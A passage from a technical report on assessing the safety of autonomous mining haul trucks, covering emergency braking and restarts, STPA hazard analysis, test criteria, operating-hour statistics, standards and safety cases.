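| Stop gently, 0.5 m/s² | 123 m | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Stop at 1 m/s² | 62 m | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Stop hard, 3 m/s² | 21 m | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On the level curve, the truck can brake at 1 m/s² without sliding, but it cannot brake hard. It therefore cannot stop in 21 m on this surface, and software that counts on doing so would put the truck in more danger than software that plans for 62 m. On the downhill curve, even the gentle stop needs slightly more grip than the road has. No fallback works well there, so the truck has to enter the curve more slowly.

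If dust shortens the sensors' range without blinding them, slowing down may be enough. On the dry 10% ramp, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h reduces the detection range the truck needs from 76 to 34 m, and at m = 0.2 from 108 to 42 m. Slowing at 1 m/s² takes 46 m, plus the distance travelled during the brake delay, so the truck has to start slowing while its sensors still have a clear view that far ahead. The retarder can begin slowing the truck at the first doubtful reading, and the main brakes can follow if the sensors confirm an obstacle. This resembles the safeguard that reduced collisions in simulation by slowing a car when its detections became unstable.

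A stopped vehicle can also endanger others. In *MirrorGuard*'s simulations, a car without the filter stopped for less than a second in a typical run because of a phantom obstacle, but the car behind, whose simulated driver took 1.75 s to react, hit it in all five runs. Permission lines should prevent such collisions between driverless trucks, but they do not control a person driving a light vehicle behind one.

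On roads, steering around an obstacle is sometimes better than braking. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, report that evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions and reduced the mean impact speed from 18.9 to 9.0 km/h compared with emergency braking alone. But a haul truck that swerves may leave its permission line and enter the path of another truck only a few metres away. Stopping within the assigned path is more predictable. The driverless construction-site forklift described in *ADAPT* (2025) also stops for obstacles instead of planning a route around them. Its obstacle check runs independently of the other perception software, so an error in that software need not disable the stop.

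Handing control to a person is useful after the truck has slowed or stopped, but too slow as an emergency response. At 20 km/h, a truck travels 56 m in the ten seconds a remote operator might need to understand the situation. The operator also depends on the radio link, so jamming could cause the emergency and also keep the operator from helping. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists a lost connection as a risk when an operator tries to move a stopped vehicle to a safer place. The truck therefore needs a fallback it can complete without the link.

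### Restarting

A truck that stopped because it lost its connection should not start merely because the connection returns. Someone may have walked up to the truck during the outage, and a working radio link does not rule that out. A truck that restarts automatically treats the absence of a stop command as proof that it is safe to move, just as in the null-return problem a truck treats the absence of a detected obstacle as proof that the path is clear. This error helps to explain the incidents in which trucks moved off or reversed after an outage.

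*Automated vehicles* notes that moving again can confuse nearby traffic that expects the vehicle to stay where it is. The Western Australian code lists remote restarting without awareness of the surroundings as a risk, and treats starting without an "all clear" as a reportable incident. In New South Wales, mines must also report unintended movement, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020).

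The check before a restart must cover places the driving sensors may miss, such as the area around the rear tyres. A person walking at 1.4 m/s can reach a truck from 10 m away in about seven seconds, so an "all clear" is soon out of date. If a sensor detects a person who then enters a blind spot, the software should assume they are still there until it detects them leaving or somebody accounts for them.

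The truck also has to re-establish its position before it moves. After a GNSS outage, the position filter may accept a much larger error than usual, so the first new position needs an independent check. A horn and a short delay can warn people, but the area still has to be checked to make sure it is clear, because someone may be unable to get away.

Requiring a person to approve every restart would be impractical if false stops were frequent. At five minutes each, approving 200 restarts a day would take almost 17 hours. An automatic restart is easier to justify if the stop was brief and working sensors kept the whole area around the truck in view throughout. If any part of the area was out of view, or if anyone may have approached, a person should confirm that it is clear before the truck restarts. Reducing false stops also makes restarts safer, because staff who approve hundreds of harmless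 restarts may begin to check less carefully.

### Speed zones, separate roads and clean sensors

Some of the most reliable protections, such as a speed zone before the wet downhill curve, do not require the truck to recognise a wrong reading. At 25 km/h instead of 40, cornering uses much less of the grip, and the braking distance falls from more than 150 m to about 18 m. The zone has to begin early enough for the truck to brake gently, to avoid slides like those at Jimblebar.

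Separating traffic removes the encounters in which an undetected vehicle could cause a collision. *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a code from the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, covers both crewed and driverless mines. It requires controls that eliminate or reduce interactions between different types of vehicles and between vehicles and pedestrians. The department also warns that having a traffic management plan does not in itself reduce risk.

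Suppose light vehicles cross the trucks' route 500 times a day and the protections fail once in 100,000 crossings. That gives about 1.8 failures a year. A separate road that removes 90% of the crossings reduces this to about 0.18, and it works equally well in dust, rain or a radio outage.

People will still have to enter the driverless area. The NSW Resources Regulator mentions inspections, repairs, road maintenance and changes of operator on crewed machines. It expects mines to control access to the area, though this does not protect a mechanic who is already inside. It also expects them to plan how people approach and isolate a truck, and to routinely verify that the most important controls work.

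Cleaning sensors reduces missed and phantom obstacles, but wiping the outside is not always enough. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists dust that settles on the image sensor inside a camera, and salt and humidity that corrode seals and let in water. A mine could place a target of known position and brightness near the fuel bay and compare each truck's readings of it over time. A gradual loss of brightness would suggest dirt or ageing, and a shift in position would suggest misalignment. The 2015 Western Australian code calls for calibration and testing after repairs, component upgrades and a return to autonomous service. A truck with a newly cleaned or replaced sensor should pass those tests before it goes back on the haul road.

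## Testing the truck and judging the safety evidence

The driverless truck that slid out of its lane on the 7-degree ramp in 2017 had "operated as designed", according to the engineers who analysed its data. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* notes that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide. Testing each part separately would probably have found nothing wrong, so an assessor also has to look for situations where working parts produce a dangerous manoeuvre.

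### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

A component-by-component failure analysis lists the parts of a system, the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and have no feedback loops between them. A haul truck has such a loop, because braking changes what its sensors detect next.

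One example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers had expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on commands instead of parts. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what can command the truck and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they identify when each command would be unsafe, and finally what could cause this. One such cause is a wrong sensor reading, because it gives the controller false information about the situation.

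Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punnekkat, in *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, list four ways a command can be unsafe. It can be missing when needed, given when it is dangerous, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or not long enough.

Both earlier worked examples fit this list. On the dry ramp, the brake command ended too soon because the tracker had dropped the broken-down vehicle. On the wet curve, the software commanded hard braking when it was dangerous. A failure analysis would cover faulty brakes but could easily omit cases where working brakes are commanded at the wrong time.

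### The shovel operator's stop command

In the MIT master's thesis *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems*, Sidhu (2019) examined the place where a crewed shovel loads a driverless truck. In STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, analysts also ask how someone could deliberately cause an unsafe command. Sidhu analysed the "autonomous-stop" command, which the shovel operator sends to the truck, and derived a constraint for each way it could be unsafe or insecure. The examples in the table illustrate the method and are not Sidhu's.

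| Stop command | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The operator's screen shows the truck in the wrong place, so the operator sees no need to stop it | The truck must also stop for people and vehicles its own sensors detect |
| Given when dangerous | The truck stops halfway across an intersection | The control system must hold back other traffic |
| Too late | The operator presses stop when the truck is 8 m from a person, but it needs 11 m | The truck must reverse slowly enough to stop within the distance the operator can see |
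| Ends too soon | The truck moves when the radio link returns, with a mechanic behind it | Only a person who has checked the area may release the truck |

The 11 m assumes a truck reversing at 11 km/h on level ground, with the total delay of 3 s from the error budget.

Sidhu then used attack trees to find ways of causing each unsafe command. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the possible routes to it below. For the last row of the table, the goal would be a truck that moves while somebody is behind it. An attacker might forge the release message or, if the truck restarts automatically, interrupt the radio link and then let it return. Requiring a local check before release protects against both attacks and against an ordinary network fault. A failure analysis would cover a broken stop button or a dead radio, but at Goonyella the truck reversed towards the excavator without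 any equipment defect.

According to Sidhu's thesis, STPA-Sec with attack trees performed better than any single method in SAE J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity. Sidhu compared the methods on their process and on the quality and number of threats they found. Finding more threats does not by itself make a truck safer, and the thesis covers only loading. A mine would have to repeat the analysis for hauling, dumping and recovering stopped trucks.

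Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues designed a system that stops machines even if a stop command never arrives. A safety controller continuously sends a signal, called a heartbeat, and the machines stop when it disappears, so a broken controller or radio link also stops them. But anyone who jams the signal can stop every machine in the zone, and a sudden stop on a wet ramp can cause a slide. The system was designed for a 5 km tunnel with a speed limit of 30 km/h, so a surface mine would have to combine the heartbeat with a stopping response suited to its roads.

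### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparative studies, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. But both helped develop the method, and the evidence from mining is less favourable.

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues worked with nine people from the industry to try four risk assessment methods on a hypothetical driverless mine. The methods produced similar information. The component failure analysis also identified the danger of pausing the wrong truck or losing communication, so such an analysis can find more than broken parts. STPA added the danger of stopping a truck too early, for example near an intersection, or too late to avoid a collision.

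The most useful finding for sensor testing came from a general hazard discussion, in which participants reported that a truck recovering from an automatic stop usually moves some distance before it recognises obstacles again. Anyone standing within that distance is in danger, even if the sensors passed every test at normal speed.

The comparison was too small to rank the methods. Participants had about 75 minutes for each method, and the STPA table covers only two haulage commands. Average effectiveness ratings ranged from 3.70 to 3.96 out of 5, but the researchers did not collect ratings from the haulage group after its workshop. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no method was enough on its own. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend systems-based methods alongside conventional hazard analysis and assessments of individual tasks.

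### A test sequence with pass criteria

The hazard analysis identifies situations to test, and the error budget gives the pass limits. Accepted tests are lacking, so an assessor may have to write the criteria. *Analysis of U.S. Surface Mining Haul-Truck-Related Fatalities* (Homer, Bickson and colleagues, 2022) called for standards and effective validation methods for collision warning and avoidance systems. The criteria below are for the example truck at 40 km/h on a dry 10% ramp.

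| Stage | Example of a pass | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | From 76 m inwards, the tracker has no gap longer than 0.4 s and places the obstacle no more than 2 m too far away | How the truck's response would change the next readings |
| Simulation with injected errors | With all the errors in the budget present at once, the truck stops at least 5 m short and stays in its lane | Whether real dust, brakes and roads behave like the simulated ones |
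| Closed course | Braking fully for a dummy revealed at 76 m, the truck stops at least 11 m short | Rare failures, or how people will behave |
| Supervised operation | No measured delay, gap or distance error exceeds the budget, and no truck restarts without the required check | Conditions that did not occur, or a capable attacker |

McNinch describes a similar progression for US government research, from public data to recordings from mines and then simulation. The plan also includes a model mine at 1/14 scale. A 522-tonne truck shrunk by that factor in every dimension would weigh about 190 kg. The model could help find errors in the software's logic, but it could not measure brake heating or how much dust a full-size truck raises.

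Recorded data used to test the truck should come from the same truck model. It should include every obstacle on the mine's list, in both dust and clear air, and with the truck reversing. The supplier must not have used these recordings to train or adjust the software. The assessor should count each separate approach to an obstacle as one test, because consecutive frames of the same rock are not independent. Showing with 95% confidence that the truck fails in fewer than 1% of approaches requires 299 approaches without a failure. The result applies only to approaches like those in the recordings.

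In simulation, engineers can inject errors into the sensor data to test perception, or into the list of detected objects to test the truck's response. The second method does not require a realistic sensor model. But Nascimento and colleagues point out that some tools only alter objects already in the simulated scene, so they cannot create a phantom obstacle. An assessor should check that the tool can create one before accepting a simulation as evidence about false stops.

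Position errors need their own criterion. Suppose the GNSS position drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s, and the truck responds to the alarm by braking at 1 m/s². Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 14 s, including 2.5 s for the brakes to act. If the truck keeps steering by GNSS, it drifts another 1.4 m while stopping. To stay within the 2.3 m of clearance from the lane example, it must detect the drift before the error reaches 0.9 m. With a drift of 0.3 m/s, the truck would move about 4 m sideways while stopping, so it must also stop using GNSS for steering as soon as the alarm sounds.

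**Closed course.** The 11 m in the table consists of the 5 m final space and the allowances for sensor errors. If the truck brakes fully in a test without such errors and stops only 5 m short, its brakes or software have used up those allowances. Engineers should then repeat the test with detections delayed by 0.4 s. They can test position errors by adding an offset to the GNSS data inside the truck, without transmitting a false signal. Tests should begin at low speed, with nobody on the course and plenty of room for the truck to slide.

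To test the restart, engineers interrupt the radio link, place a dummy close behind or in front of the stationary truck, and restore the link. The truck passes if it stays still until someone who has checked the area releases it. A separate trial should measure how far the truck moves before its obstacle detection works again. Even after thirty trials without a failure, the true probability of failure could still be almost 10%.

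The first trucks should work under supervision, at reduced speed and without crewed vehicles nearby. A supervisor with a stop button offers limited protection at full speed, since the example truck travels about 65 m before it stops. The mine should check the truck's data against an independent record of people and vehicles to find obstacles the truck missed. It should also examine every manual override, because Hassall and colleagues' participants warned that one person can approve an override while somebody else enters the area.

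**Retesting.** Leveson (2026) observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. After each software update, the supplier should rerun the recorded data and simulations and compare the results with the previous version's. A change to the sensors, tracking or braking also requires closed-course tests.

Road changes can invalidate a test even if the truck stays the same. If a new ramp has a gradient of 12% instead of 10%, the required detection range at 40 km/h rises from 108 to 124 m when m = 0.2. At a new intersection, someone should also check that the signs on the ground match the control system, because the two did not match before the 2014 water cart collision. Gradual changes, such as a road becoming more slippery, need a measured limit at which the mine slows the trucks and repeats the assessment.

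### What operating hours can prove

Suppliers often cite hours or kilometres without an accident. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate r per hour. The probability of having none in N hours is then

P(no accidents) = e^(−rN)

This probability is 5% when rN is about 3. After N hours without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3/N.

Rio Tinto's autonomous sites had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours. To show that a truck's rate is below that figure, a supplier would need about 11 million hours without a near miss. A fleet of 50 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would take 37 years to log those hours. If one near miss occurred, the supplier would need about 17.6 million hours.

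The world's fleet could accumulate 11 million hours in about four months if all 5,684 trucks in GlobalData's count worked without drivers, but those trucks have different sensors, software and roads. The 24.7 million km that Fortescue cited is about a million hours at an assumed average speed of 25 km/h. Even with no accidents, that record would show only that the accident rate was below about three per million hours.

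Updates and unusual conditions reduce the useful hours further. If the supplier changes the software every three months, the 50 trucks collect only 75,000 hours with each version, which gives an upper bound of 40 accidents per million hours. Hours from earlier versions can still count if engineers show that the update could not affect the relevant behaviour. If dust is present 2% of the time, a million hours contain only 20,000 dusty ones, which gives an upper bound of 150 accidents per million hours of driving in dust.

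The formula is even less useful for attacks, because an attacker does not act at a constant rate. Eleven million hours without an attack do not show how the truck would respond to one. An assessor should instead ask whether the truck responds safely to a specified type of interference, and let testers search for conditions in which it responds unsafely. If they find none in 200 hours, the assessor should record their skills, equipment and access with the result, since a better-informed team might find some.

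### Standards, codes and law

No single document covers dust, faults, deliberate interference and haul truck movements in enough detail to replace these tests. A contract should name the edition of each standard, because requirements change.

**ISO 17757** is the international safety standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines. The current edition is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024. It covers the machines, their hardware and software, and supporting infrastructure. It does not cover remote control, which has a separate standard, ISO 15817, so an assessor should ask about both if staff can drive a stopped truck remotely.

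The first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), lists missed or late detections, phantom objects, wrong locations and misclassification as perception failures. It requires a documented risk assessment. It also requires that after someone uses the all-stop or remote stop, the machine restarts only when an operator takes action. However, it only recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delays before these stop systems activate the brakes. Those delays are part of the error budget, so a mine should require suppliers to state them as a condition of purchase, whichever edition applies.

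**ISO 21448** (2022) deals with hazards that arise when a road vehicle works as designed but its design is inadequate, such as a camera that cannot see a person against the sun. It helps engineers find hazardous situations that a component failure analysis misses. But it covers neither mining trucks nor deliberate attacks, so compliance alone is not enough evidence that a haul truck is safe.

**IEC 62443** is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. A supplier that claims compliance should name the part, edition and security level. The levels run from 1, which protects against accidental or casual misuse, to 4, which protects against attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. The series can be used to assess the control room, radio network and software updates, but it does not test whether a LiDAR accepts a false echo.

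Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining dates from 2015, before most of the sensor attacks described in the research literature. The state's chief inspector of mines, Martin Ralph, told Australia's Mining Monthly that his agency was reviewing the code to reflect new safety legislation and changes in technology. An assessor should check whether a revised version has replaced it.

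**The EU Machinery Regulation** (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of interventions in that software. The regulation applies to machines placed on the market or put into service in the EU, so it does not directly bind mines in Australia or China. Which attacks on a sensor count as reasonably foreseeable is also open to argument.

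Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider the existing mining standards and guidelines incomplete because they cover too little of how people and technology work together. The incident records support this criticism, since in several accidents someone misread a display or misunderstood a stop. Leveson objects more generally that certification is still based on the idea that accidents result from component failures, an idea that software undermines.

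### The safety case and its assumptions

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its claims should be narrow enough to test. One such claim is that the truck, descending a dry 10% ramp at up to 34 km/h, stops at least 5 m short of a 40 cm stone. "The truck detects rocks reliably" is too vague. The evidence for the narrower claim would include the range of unbroken detection, measured delays and braking tests. That claim would not cover the same ramp when wet, or a smaller stone.

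Leveson warns that pressure to avoid expensive changes can turn a late safety assessment into a formality. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, for example, the accident report criticised the safety assessors for trying to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. A mine can reduce this risk by setting the pass criteria before buying the trucks. It should also ask for failed tests, false stops, overrides and known gaps in detection, as well as successful results.

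Each claim also depends on assumptions, and Leveson proposes monitoring these to detect when a design is no longer safe. Assumptions about attackers need dates because attackers' abilities can change while the truck stays the same. In 2024, an engineer could correctly have written in a safety case that nobody had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing at normal driving speeds. Sato and colleagues demonstrated it in February 2025, which made that statement obsolete.

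Assumptions about software attacks can become outdated even faster. In 2026, AI models became much better at exploiting software flaws. Someone with less skill may now be able to carry out an attack on a control room that previously required a specialist. A network designed to withstand IEC 62443 level 2 attackers, who have simple means and general skills, could therefore face methods previously expected from level 3 attackers. AI helps less with keeping a laser on a moving truck or placing a mirror beside a haul road, so the safety case should treat physical and software attacks separately.

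For each type of attack, the safety case should state the access, knowledge and equipment it assumes the attacker has, the date of the supporting evidence, and what would trigger a review. For example, the mine could review these entries every six months, and immediately after researchers publish an attack on a sensor model its trucks use.
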